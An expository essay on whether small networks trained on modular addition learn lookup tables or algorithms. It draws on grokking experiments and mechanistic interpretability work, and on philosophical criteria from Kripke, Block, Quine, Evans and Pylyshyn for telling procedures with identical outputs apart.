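# Lookup tables and algorithms in neural networks trained on small finite tasks

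## Modular addition, lookup tables and delayed generalisation

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the outputs match a set of examples. Even when the outputs match, the weights may either store the examples one by one or carry out a calculation that also works for other inputs. Researchers usually distinguish these cases by testing the network on inputs left out of training. However, some tasks have so few possible inputs that an experimenter can train on all of them, leaving none for testing.

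A task has a *finite domain* if all its possible inputs can be listed, and a training set has *full coverage* if it contains every one of those inputs. A *lookup table* is a procedure that stores a separate answer for each input, as a printed multiplication table does. An *algorithm* here is a procedure that uses the same few steps to produce the answers to many inputs, as long multiplication does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain networks by working out what their internal parts compute, need to know which of the two a network has learned, and they can check this most closely on small finite tasks.

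### Addition modulo p

To add two numbers modulo p, add them as usual, divide by p and keep the remainder. Clock hours work this way with p = 12: five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. The inputs a and b are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, and so is the answer. With p = 5 there are 25 possible questions, and all the answers fit in a small grid:

| a \ b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
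| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each row is the row above shifted one place to the left, with the leftmost number moved to the right end. A lookup table grows with the square of p, from 25 answers here to 12,769 at p = 113, while the rule can still be stated in one sentence. Some procedures are mostly a table but also use a simple rule. One that treats a + b and b + a as the same question needs only 15 stored answers instead of 25, or 6,441 instead of 12,769.

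The grid looks orderly to people because they already know the order of the numbers, but a network starts without that information. It receives each number as a *one-hot vector*, a list of p entries that are all 0 except for a single 1 in the position of that number, so that for p = 5 the number 3 becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Any two different one-hot vectors are equally far apart, so nothing in the input places 3 nearer to 4 than to 0. Some tasks that look different to us are therefore the same task for the network. For example, multiplying the numbers 1 to 4 modulo 5 gives the same grid as adding modulo 4 if we rename 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 4 as 2, and leave 3 unchanged.

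The network first multiplies a one-hot vector by a matrix of weights, which picks out one column of that matrix. This column is the symbol's *embedding*, a list of numbers (128 in the standard setup below) that training can set to any values. Strictly speaking, then, each of these networks contains a lookup table with one entry per symbol. The dispute is over whether it also contains a far larger one, with an entry per *pair* of symbols.

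The network outputs a score, called a *logit*, for each possible answer, and its answer is the number with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the p logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Training minimises the *loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. If the network gave all 113 answers equal scores, the loss would be ln 113, about 4.7. A loss near zero means that the network assigns almost all the probability to the correct answer.

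### Training, memorisation and weight decay

The *training set* contains the pairs used to adjust the weights. The other pairs form the *held-out set*, also called the test or validation set, which is never used to adjust the weights. The *training fraction* is the share of all possible pairs in the training set. An *epoch* is one pass through the training set. In several of the experiments below, each step uses the whole training set, so one step is one epoch.

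*Memorisation* means that a network answers the training pairs correctly but does no better than chance on held-out pairs. The term describes behaviour, and these scores alone do not establish that the weights implement a lookup table, although that is the natural reading of the word.

*Weight decay* shrinks every weight slightly at every training step, regardless of the loss. With the common settings of a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, each weight shrinks by 0.1% per step, so a weight that does not affect the loss falls to about 37% of its original size after 1,000 steps. This steadily pushes the network towards solutions that work with small weights.

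### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the behaviour that made modular arithmetic popular among researchers. At OpenAI, they trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) on complete operation tables like the one above. The operations included addition, subtraction and division modulo 97, several polynomials, and the composition of permutations of five objects. In each run they trained the network on a random share of the table and had it fill in the rest, which they liken to solving a Sudoku.

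Their main run used division modulo 97, with half of the table for training. Accuracy on the training half was nearly perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely rose above the 1% expected from guessing before step 100,000, and matched the training half only near step 1,000,000. Anyone who had stopped the run at step 10,000 could reasonably have concluded that the network had memorised its examples and would never generalise. They named this late rise in held-out accuracy *grokking*, after a word for understanding something thoroughly.

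The delay depends heavily on the training fraction and disappears when enough of the table is used for training. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the amount of data the networks needed, compared with most of the other adjustments they tried. Grokking does not seem to require it, since they switched it off for their main demonstration of how late generalisation can come. However, later one-layer networks trained on addition did not grok without weight decay or some similar regularisation. These results are compatible because the two setups differ in depth, operation and training procedure, but together they rule out a simple claim that weight decay causes grokking.

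Two less famous results in the same paper bear more directly on the distinction between tables and rules. On some operations, the networks never generalised within the allotted steps. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, this was true at every training fraction up to 95%, and the paper concludes that these networks had in effect just memorised the data. Whether the same kind of network, trained in the same way, memorises or generalises can therefore depend on the operation. In the other experiment, some of the training equations were given wrong answers. The networks still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, wrong answers included, and up to about 1,000 such exceptions did little harm to accuracy on the held-out pairs. A single network can apparently combine a method that works across the table with a sizeable list of stored exceptions, so "table or algorithm?" is at least sometimes a question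 of proportion.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, later induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from the arithmetic tasks where it had first appeared. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in models that are not neural networks, including linear regression. A late jump in held-out accuracy on arithmetic is compatible with a network replacing a table with a rule, but it is weaker evidence for this because such jumps also occur in models where that explanation would be hard to apply.

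The delay before grokking also varies between runs. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) measured the delay as the number of steps between 99% accuracy on the training pairs and 99% on the held-out pairs. They trained a small network on 20% of the 9,409 pairs for addition modulo 97. In their reference run, training accuracy reached 100% at step 1,000 and held-out accuracy passed 99% at step 33,000. Of five runs with different random starting weights, four grokked after delays of 20,000 to 210,000 steps, and one had not grokked after 400,000 steps.

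During the long plateau in that reference run, held-out accuracy was about 19.9%. Manir and Rupa describe this as near chance, but a guess among 97 answers is right only about 1% of the time. The design of the network probably explains the gap. It sums the embeddings of a and b before doing anything else, so it cannot distinguish (3, 8) from (8, 3), and learning the answer to one also gives it the answer to the other. With 20% of pairs in training, just under 20% of the held-out pairs should have their reversed pair in the training set, which is very close to the observed accuracy. If this explanation is right, the network had only memorised its training pairs during the plateau, and its built-in symmetry made about a fifth of the held-out pairs equivalent to pairs it had already seen.

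### The standard setup

Most of the detailed evidence about tables and algorithms comes from one small network and close variants of it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the reference version on addition modulo 113 and worked out how it computes its answers. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs. A random 30% of them (3,830) form the training set, and the other 8,939 form the held-out set.

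The network is a one-layer transformer that reads a, b and an equals sign, in that order.

1. Each symbol becomes a vector of 128 numbers (the *width* of the network), the sum of its embedding and a second vector that encodes its position.
2. Four *attention heads* copy information from the positions of a and b to the position of the equals sign. Each head takes a weighted average of the vectors there, and the weights in this average themselves depend on a and b.
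3. A block of 512 *hidden units* (also called neurons) processes the result. Each unit adds up the 128 numbers with its own weights plus a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise.
4. Two further matrices turn the 512 outputs into 113 logits, one for each possible answer.

Nanda and colleagues trained this network for 40,000 epochs using the AdamW optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Across five random starting points, the network had memorised the training pairs by about epoch 1,400. Held-out accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100%. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, re-ran the publicly released epoch-40,000 version of the network. It was correct on all 12,769 pairs, with an average loss of about 0.00000024.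 Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026), in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, still used the same modulus, training fraction and network dimensions as their defaults, but changed the optimiser.

Researchers study such a network largely by *ablation*. They remove one part of the calculation, by setting its output to zero or to its average value, and measure how much worse the answers get. The reference network has a side path that carries the hidden units' input directly to the output. When Nanda and colleagues set that path to zero, accuracy did not change. When they set the attention heads to zero, the loss rose to 24.3, far worse than the 4.7 of a network that gives every answer equal probability. The network therefore needs the attention heads for this task but not the side path. With this and other methods, they concluded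 that the network represents numbers as a few periodic waves and adds them using trigonometric identities, which is an algorithm.

A network with perfect accuracy on the 8,939 held-out pairs cannot be just looking up the 3,830 training answers. A plain table of those answers has no entry for any held-out pair, and even a table that used a + b = b + a would get only about 30% of them right.

In principle, the network is large enough to store the whole table. Its matrices contain roughly 226,000 weights, while a complete list of 12,769 answers, each one of 113 possibilities, amounts to about 87,000 bits of information, or less than half a bit per weight. The corrupted equations of Power and colleagues suggest that networks can learn to store such a table with little trouble. If the same network were trained on all 12,769 pairs, it would reach a perfect score on addition, and presumably also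 on the polynomial that no network managed to generalise. With no pairs held out, that score would not show whether the network had stored a table or computed a rule, so telling the two apart would require other evidence.

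## Why a complete set of correct answers does not reveal the procedure

Checking the answers more carefully would not help, because the difficulty comes from the domain being finite. The argument has four steps:

1. A finite domain has some number N of inputs, so someone could list them all with the correct answer next to each. For addition modulo p, N is p².
2. "Find the input in the list and read off the answer" is then a correct procedure. Every function on a finite domain therefore has a lookup table, whether or not it also has a simple rule.
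3. Any other correct procedure gives the same N answers, since otherwise it would not be correct.
4. A perfect score on all N inputs therefore establishes only that the network implements some correct procedure, which could be the table or any of the algorithms.

Two procedures are *extensionally equivalent* if they give the same output on every input in the domain. A researcher needs an *intensional criterion* to tell which one a system uses, meaning a test of how the system produces its answers as well as which answers it gives. The philosopher Gareth Evans and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn each proposed such criteria.

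A perfect score is equally probable whether the network uses a lookup table or an algorithm, so it should not change anyone's view of which is more likely. There may be other reasons to think one is more likely. For example, weight decay might favour an algorithm.

### Three networks for addition modulo 5

Extensionally equivalent networks are easy to build by hand at p = 5. Each network below receives a and b as one-hot vectors x and y, where xᵢ is 1 if a = i and 0 otherwise. As in the reference transformer, the hidden units apply ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

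The *table network* has 25 hidden units, one for each pair (i, j). Each unit computes ReLU(xᵢ + yⱼ − 1), which is 1 if a = i and b = j. Otherwise the sum inside the ReLU is 0 or −1, and the unit outputs 0. Exactly one unit is therefore active for each question, and a connection of weight 1 runs from it to the right answer. For 3 + 4, the unit for (3, 4) adds 1 to the score for answer 2. We could produce any of the 5²⁵ (about 3 × 10¹⁷) possible grids by rewiring the 25 connections, so the design does not rely on the answers following any rule.

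The *counting network* adds the two integers and subtracts 5 if the sum reaches 5. Its input weights are the numbers 0 to 4, which turn the one-hot vectors into the ordinary sum s = a + b. Three hidden units then compute ReLU(s), ReLU(s − 4) and ReLU(s − 5), and the network combines them as

r = ReLU(s) − 5 × ReLU(s − 4) + 5 × ReLU(s − 5).

The value r equals s when s is at most 4, and s − 5 when s is 5 or more. For 3 + 4, s is 7, so r is 7 − 15 + 10 = 2. Each answer c gets the score 2cr − c², which is highest at c = r. The same three units would work for any p, with p and p − 1 in place of 5 and 4.

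The *circle network* puts the five numbers at steps of 72° around a circle and adds their angles. The number 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. They add up to 504°, which is 144° after a full turn, the position of 2. Because the circle wraps around, the network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 5. It stores each position as a cosine and a sine, and adds angles using the identity cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and its counterpart for sines. ReLU units cannot multiply in general, but only a limited number of products occur at p = 5, and enough units can reproduce all of them exactly. The score for each answer is the cosine of the angle between its position and the total. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied uses a version of this method with several circles.

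These are the scores that the three networks give for 3 + 4:

| Network | Answer 0 | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Counting | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Circle | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

All three choose answer 2, and they also agree on the other 24 questions. Their scores differ, but the procedure cannot be identified from the scores either, because a table can reproduce them. Only one hidden unit of the table network is active at a time, so its scores are the weights leading out of that unit. If we set those weights to the counting network's scores for each pair, such as 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0 for (3, 4), the two networks would produce identical scores. This would require a much larger table. At p = 113 it would need about 1.44 million entries, one for each possible answer to each pair, instead of 12,769.

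We can also combine the two methods by adding a table unit for one pair to the counting network. If its outgoing weight is large enough, that unit determines the answer for that pair and the counting units determine the rest. There are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, ways to divide the 25 pairs between the two methods, and all of them give the correct answer for every pair.

The table network and the counting network respond differently to inputs that are not questions in the task. Suppose that b is 0 and that x contains 0.5 in the position for 1 and 0.5 in the position for 3. Two units of the table network are then half active, and answers 1 and 3 tie for the highest score. The counting network computes s = 2 and answers 2. The addition grid has no correct answer for such a blend, so we cannot predict a network's response from its accuracy on the grid. An experimenter can use blends to study how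 the network works.

### Held-out pairs and Kripke's quus

Held-out pairs provide evidence because the training examples don't determine their answers. If m pairs are missing from the training set, each could have any of p answers, so p^m different functions agree with all the training examples. If 4 + 4 is the only missing pair at p = 5, there are five such functions. Addition gives 3, and the other four give 0, 1, 2 or 4. With two missing pairs there are 25 functions. In the reference setup at p = 113, with 8,939 pairs held out, the number of functions has more than 18,000 digits. Only one of them is addition, so a network whose method had nothing to do with addition would be extremely unlikely to get every held-out pair right.

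When m = 0, p^m is 1, so the training examples determine the function completely. There is still no limit on the number of procedures that compute it.

The philosopher Saul Kripke made the case with missing inputs famous in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagined someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and defined a function called "quus" that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. For 68 + 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. All the person's past answers fit both functions, and Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that they meant "plus" all along. Saying that they learned to add by counting does not help, because they have counted only finitely many things, and the sceptic can raise the same doubt about "count".

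A function that matches addition modulo 5 everywhere except at 4 + 4 is a small version of quus. Asking for 4 + 4 would expose it, just as asking for 68 + 57 would expose someone who had been using quus. Checking every answer removes this kind of doubt, because no untested question remains on which two candidate functions could differ. But it can't distinguish the table network from the circle network, because both give the same answer to every question in the task.

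The count of p^m treats all the functions alike, although training may be far more likely to reach some than others. It measures how much the examples leave undetermined. To predict which function a network is likely to learn, we would need to know more about training.

### Block's conversation machine

Philosophers made a similar argument about conversation long before researchers trained networks on addition grids. In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) considered the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever someone types. He described a machine that would have this capacity but, he argued, no intelligence.

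Block's machine relies on people being able to type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. A huge team could in principle list all the ones in which one party always replies sensibly. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds a conversation that begins with A, B and C, and types its fourth sentence. Block said this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" because all the cleverness in its replies came from the programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

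He made the same point with a chess player called Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius. Jones is copying each grandmaster's moves into the other game, so his moves are as good as theirs, but they are no evidence that he plays well.

Applied to modular addition, the argument depends only on the observation that a stored list can match the behaviour of a very different process, not on any view about what intelligence is.

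One objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block estimated that an hour-long test would require about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. His main response was that he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and that a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) accepts that Block's lookup-table machine is logically possible, but argues that the test can rule it out in practice. The table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, because each additional word multiplies the number of possible conversations. Shieber generously assumes that the universe can store 10²⁰⁰ bits. A table covering every conversation would exceed that once the conversations reached about 670 bits, or 140 words of English, which take less than a minute to say.

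A judge can try only a few conversations, so a machine with a partial table might pass by luck. Shieber deals with this by repeating the test. If a machine can handle less than half of all possible conversations, the chance that it handles more than three quarters of k random ones is below e^(−k/16), or about 1 in 500 for k = 100. A machine that keeps passing can therefore handle a large share of all conversations, which no table that fits in the universe could do.

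In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber also accounted for the time a signal needs to reach the stored answer. This reduced the longest conversation a memorising machine could support from about 37 seconds to about 27. A machine with a radius of one mile and a terabit of storage per cubic centimetre could support less than six seconds.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that because any conversation people could actually have is finite, a lookup table for it exists in principle, and so does a computer program that passes the Turing test. Anyone who thinks that computers cannot pass therefore has to argue about the resources required. Aaronson also discusses the view that a program small enough to be built would need internal representations of concepts and some capacity to reason, because otherwise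 nobody could explain how it passed with so little storage. He finds this view interesting but declines to say whether small size could make a program sentient.

Shieber's argument supports inferring a system's procedure from its behaviour, as long as a table of the tested domain would be larger than anything the system could store. This condition holds for ordinary addition of long numbers, since there are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, but not for addition modulo 113.

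### Storing the table for p = 113

The complete table for p = 113 takes about 87,000 bits, at log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits per answer. The reference transformer has about 227,000 parameters, including biases, so storing the table would take 0.38 bits per parameter. Computers usually store each parameter in 32 bits, but training cannot set all of those bits to useful values, so a fairer comparison would use the amount of information that trained networks store per parameter.

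Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much data a transformer can store per weight by training transformers on random sequences. Random data contains no pattern to learn, so a network can only do better than guessing by storing the data. They enlarged the dataset until the amount stored stopped growing, and found a limit of about 3.6 bits per weight. Their one-layer network of width 128, the closest in shape to the reference transformer, stored 3.65 bits per weight. At that rate the reference transformer could hold about 830,000 bits, more than nine times what the table requires.

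A task closer to modular addition gives a stricter estimate. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on pairs of numbers with randomly chosen answers and found that they stored only about 0.785 bits per weight. At that rate, the reference transformer could store around 178,000 bits, still twice the size of the table. The figure is approximate because their networks had two layers and one attention head, while the reference transformer has one layer and four heads.

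They also found that memorising random answers takes roughly 12 × e^(11.1f) epochs, where f is the fraction of this capacity that the answers take up. The full table would take up about 49% of the capacity of a network with 227,000 weights. For a network in the family they studied, the formula then gives about 2,800 epochs, so the table not only fits but also looks feasible to learn in training.

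The hand-built table network uses one hidden unit per pair, which requires 12,769 units at p = 113. The reference transformer has 512, or one for every 25 pairs, so to store a table it would have to spread the answers over shared units and weights. Failing to find a unit dedicated to each pair would therefore not rule out a table.

An experimenter could try to make the argument from size work by using a smaller network. At 0.785 bits per weight, a network needs about 111,000 weights to store 87,000 bits, while at 3.6 bits per weight it needs only about 24,000. Between those sizes, whether the full table fits depends on which estimate we trust. Both estimates also come from networks trained on random data, and the addition table is far from random. Using a + b = b + a alone cuts it to about 44,000 bits. If a small network gets every answer right, we can be fairly confident that it has not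 stored 12,769 unrelated answers, but it might still have stored a compressed table.

Song and Ye trained networks to do modular division on half of the possible pairs. For several primes, including 113, the smallest networks that reached nearly perfect accuracy on both halves had slightly fewer weights than the estimated number needed to store the training half. Song and Ye interpret this as a sign that training can find algorithms more compact than the data.

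Larger networks in the same experiments had enough estimated capacity to store all their training answers, but some still generalised without memorising first. Song and Ye suggest that this depends on whether a network memorises or generalises faster. They timed networks of different sizes memorising random answers and generalising on division. Memorising sped up more with size than generalising did. The size at which memorising became faster was correlated with the size at which networks began to memorise first and generalise later, though the two did not match exactly. A network that could store every answer in a table may therefore still learn an algorithm if it can do so faster than it can memorise.

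## What can distinguish two procedures that give the same answers

Linguists faced this problem with grammars. A grammar is a set of rules for building the sentences of a language, and two different grammars can produce the same sentences. By 1970 Noam Chomsky and his followers held that native speakers unconsciously follow one particular grammar, and that linguists should find it. The philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that this claim had a clear meaning and described what would give it one.

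### Quine's two grammars

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined Danish boys learning English at two schools. One school teaches an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin, and the other teaches a streamlined one by the linguist Otto Jespersen. The two grammars are supposed to allow exactly the same sentences, and the boys end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* every boy's speech, because both describe it correctly. But each grammar *guides* only the half of the boys who have learned it and can state it. Both grammars also fit the speech of native English speakers, but neither guides them.

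Fitting a rule is easy. Quine points out that even falling bodies fit the law of falling bodies. Any network that gets all 12,769 sums right fits the rule for addition modulo 113, and it fits the complete table equally well. Guiding, as Quine defines it, requires being able to state the rule, which these networks cannot do because they can only output a number. The claim that such a network "has learned an algorithm" therefore requires more than fitting and less than guiding, as does Chomsky's claim about speakers.

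Quine did not call the claim in between false, but he asked for evidence that came from what speakers are disposed to do in observable circumstances. Their judgements about which sentences are well formed cannot help, since equivalent grammars agree on all of those. He suggested looking at which transformations or inferences speakers accept. He also explained why we cannot simply ask them. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, while the other divides it into A and BC. If we ask native speakers which division is the real one, we are asking a question that we do not yet understand ourselves.

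Once a network has been tested on every input of a finite task, any further evidence about which procedure it uses has to come from how it learned its answers or from what happens when someone interferes with its parts. Gareth Evans proposed using both kinds of evidence for human speakers.

### Evans's hundred sentences

Evans (1981), in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge*, considered a tiny language with ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). A sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are 100 sentences. "Fa" means that John is bald, and "Gb" means that Harry is happy. We can state the meanings of all 100 in two ways:

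- The *list* has 100 axioms, one for each sentence, such as "Fa is true if and only if John is bald".
- The *compositional theory* has 21 axioms. Ten give the bearers of the names ("a denotes John"), and ten give the conditions for the predicates ("an object satisfies F if and only if it is bald"). The last is a combining rule: a sentence is true if and only if the object that its name denotes satisfies its predicate.

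The two theories assign the same meaning to every sentence, and the list is a 10 × 10 lookup table. Evans chose a finite language to show that there can be good evidence for rules even where a speaker could have learned every sentence separately. With an infinite language, we would have to credit speakers with rules, because nobody can learn infinitely many sentences one at a time.

Understanding new sentences does not show that someone knows the compositional theory rather than the list. The list also contains entries for sentences the speaker has never heard, so someone who somehow knew the whole list would understand those too. For this reason, Evans rejected as it stands the proposal that people who know the list needed training on every sentence while people who know the theory can understand new ones, though he thought it was nearly right.

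He therefore defined the difference by the speaker's internal states. A speaker who knows the list has 100 of them, each of which causes the right reaction to one sentence. A speaker who knows the compositional theory has only 20, one for each name and predicate. Two of these states help cause the reaction to each sentence, and each state helps cause the reactions to ten sentences.

The decisive evidence would be a causal explanation of how the speaker understands sentences, presumably from neuroscience, because it would show whether all the sentences containing the name a depend on a common state. Evans thought that we could have good evidence without it. Suppose a speaker understands the 25 sentences made from five names and the predicates F to J, and then learns what Ff and Gf mean, where f is a new name. If the compositional theory is right, she should now also understand Hf, If and Jf,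 and no other new sentences. The list gives us no reason to expect this. If she does understand them, we could still defend the list with extra assumptions, but it would be hard to explain why she understands those three in particular.

If a speaker who loses "Fa" through forgetting or brain damage always loses every other sentence containing a, this also favours the compositional theory. Evans also mentioned perception experiments, such as playing clicks during speech to find out how listeners divide up what they hear. These are relevant because a compositional speaker has to hear "Fa" as containing a.

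Testing a network on held-out pairs corresponds to Evans's evidence from acquisition, and it is impossible when training covers every pair. Evidence from loss is still available, since an experimenter can damage any part of the network, or retrain it on some of the pairs and see what happens to the others. Even the decisive evidence is easier to get than in a brain, because an experimenter can read every weight and activation exactly.

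Addition is more complicated than Evans's language. A speaker of that language who knows what a and F mean has nothing left to work out, because the meaning of "Fa" simply puts the two together. But knowing the numbers 3 and 4 does not give us their sum modulo 5, so something has to combine them, which could be a rule or a table of pairs. A transformer's embedding already gives each number one state that is shared by every pair containing it. Overwriting the embedding of 3 at p = 113 would therefore disturb all 225 pairs that contain a 3, even if everything after the embedding were a plain table. An informative loss experiment must therefore damage something later in the calculation.

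### Wright's objections

Crispin Wright, the philosopher whose challenge Evans was answering, accepted in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (1986) that evidence about acquisition and loss would be highly significant, but denied that it favours the compositional theory. We could keep the list and add a hypothesis about causes, for example that a single brain state is involved in understanding every sentence that contains *a*. The list would then account for the same evidence, and the added hypothesis is not about meaning.

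This objection is a bigger problem for Evans's aims than for ours. Evans wanted to justify a theory of what words mean. When we ask whether a network uses a table, we want to know whether its answers share causes, and the answers in Wright's amended list do. We could call that list "a table whose entries share parts", but it would no longer store a separate answer for each input.

Another of Wright's points matters more for addition. The compositional theory has 21 axioms, but Evans described only 20 states. No state corresponds to the combining rule, because Evans's definitions of knowing a name or a predicate already include knowing how to join them. Wright concluded that Evans had not given a satisfactory account of what the axioms describe. For modular addition, we are unsure about the combining step itself, so Evans's states for individual symbols do not resolve that uncertainty.

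Wright also objected that Evans's account was circular, since it defined knowing a name partly in terms of knowing predicates, and knowing a predicate partly in terms of knowing names. This problem is less serious for networks, where we can identify an internal state by its place in the calculation and measure it directly.

Wright offered a different way of connecting theories to speakers, using homing pigeons as his example. We can write a program that would get a device home from unfamiliar places using the information a pigeon can sense, and then investigate how the bird embodies such a program. On this approach, each axiom need not correspond to exactly one state, which suits a network whose 512 hidden units may each contribute to many steps of a calculation. The weak point is the word "embody", which Wright said urgently needed clarifying.

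### Davies and common causes

In 1987 Martin Davies published a stricter version of Evans's criterion in a paper subtitled "Can a Five Per Cent Difference Matter?", presumably referring to the difference between 21 axioms and 20. Davies considered a third theory for the same 100 sentences, with ten axioms for names and ten for predicates. It has no separate combining rule because each predicate's axiom also covers how that predicate combines with names. According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a post on the philosophy blog In the Space of Reasons, Davies proposed to distinguish the theories with 20 and 21 axioms by how a speaker's understanding changes when an axiom is revised. Revising the separate combining rule changes the speaker's understanding of all 100 sentences at once, while the theory without that rule would need ten revisions, one for each predicate, to produce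 the same change.

Davies also gave an example in which the evidence from loss is misleading. A speaker stores the list of 100 meanings in a 10 × 10 memory whose cells need two kinds of nutrient to survive. When a nutrient supply fails, she loses a whole group of sentences together, just as if she had forgotten a name or a predicate. Her losses look compositional although she has stored a list. Davies argued that the supply system is not sensitive to the information in the cells, so it would fail in the same pattern whatever they contained.

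Two procedures that give the same answers can respond differently to a correction. Suppose a speaker understands ten sentences containing the name a, then learns that a now refers to Bill instead of John. If one state is the common cause of her understanding of all ten sentences, a single correction changes all ten appropriately. If she has a separate memory entry for each sentence, correcting the entry for "Fa" leaves the other nine as they were. The criterion for saying that a system uses an algorithm then has two requirements. If the algorithm derives several answers from one item of information, those answers must have a common cause in the system, and a change to that cause must change the answers in the way the algorithm implies.

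*In the Space of Reasons* doubts that revision is enough. It argues that revision only links the theory more tightly to the causal structure, so some equivalent of the nutrient supply might imitate it too. I think the imitation would be hard to build without including the rule. To spread a correction from "Fa" to "Ga", a mechanism would have to work out that if "Fa" now means that Bill is bald, "Ga" must mean that Bill is happy. A mechanism that can do this for any name and predicate already combines names and predicates systematically.

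The hand-built networks for addition modulo 5 illustrate a revision experiment. If we add 1 to the sum that each hidden unit of the counting network receives, the answers to all 25 questions move up by one, with 4 becoming 0. The counting network therefore has an internal quantity that we can change to get predictable new answers. In the table network, adding 1 to the input of each of the 25 hidden units doubles the output of the unit for the current pair and switches on the eight units that share one of its numbers. All five answers then tie for every question.

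As with the embedding, some changes are uninformative because they work on every network. For instance, shifting the output labels by one would also move every answer of the table network up by one. The informative changes are those made between the embedding and the final scores.

### Marr's levels and Pylyshyn's strong equivalence

David Marr, who studied vision, gave the most widely used vocabulary for these distinctions in his book *Vision* (1982). He distinguished three levels at which we can explain a system that processes information:

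1. The *computational* level concerns what the system computes and why.
2. The level of *representation and algorithm* concerns how the system encodes its inputs and outputs, and the steps that lead from one to the other.
3. The level of *implementation* concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps.

In Marr's terms, "addition modulo 113" describes a network at the computational level, and a perfect score on all pairs establishes that description. The weights and activations belong to the implementational level. A lookup table and an algorithm differ at the algorithmic level, which researchers have to infer from the other two. Marr counted representation as part of this level because some encodings make some steps easier. The circle network represents numbers as angles, so it needs no separate step to take the remainder.

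In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Zenon Pylyshyn asked what a computer model must do, beyond giving the same answers, to work the same way as a person. He called two systems *weakly equivalent* if they compute the same function, and *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. Since nobody can observe a mental algorithm directly, he looked for evidence in how the use of resources varies with the input. Someone who adds by counting up should take longer when there is more to count, while someone who remembers each sum has no such reason to slow down on larger numbers. The test compares these patterns of variation, so a computer can pass it even if it is a million times faster than a person on every problem.

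Running time mostly fails to distinguish procedures in a fixed-depth network, meaning one that always passes its input through the same number of layers. The reference transformer performs the same matrix multiplications for 0 + 0 as for 112 + 111, so its running time gives no evidence about its method. The table, counting and circle networks also each take the same time on every pair.

We can learn something by comparing networks instead of inputs, measuring how fast the smallest network that solves addition modulo p grows with p. Going from p = 113 to p = 227 roughly doubles the modulus and multiplies the information in the complete table by 4.6, while only the input and output layers of the counting network grow. Slow growth would be good evidence that the smallest networks do not use a table, but it would not show how larger networks work.

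Other quantities vary between inputs in a fixed-depth network, such as how far the correct answer's score exceeds the next best, or how much noise the network tolerates before it makes a mistake. They are weaker evidence than Pylyshyn's timings, because a memorised table can also produce this variation if training leaves some entries stronger than others. A model that writes out its working before answering can take a varying number of steps, so his original test can be used on it.

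### Whether there is a fact about sameness

All of these criteria assume that two algorithms can have something in common. We usually think of an algorithm as more abstract than a program, since many programs can implement the same algorithm. That suggests sorting programs into groups, one for each algorithm. Andreas Blass, Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich argued in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* (2009) that no such sorting matches what people mean by "the same algorithm", partly because people judge sameness differently for different purposes.

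We can build the hybrid networks for addition modulo 5 by starting with the counting network and adding one table unit at a time, each taking over one more input pair, until the table determines all 25 answers. The first and last networks clearly use different methods, so some step must change the method, but it is hard to accept that a single stored exception could do so.

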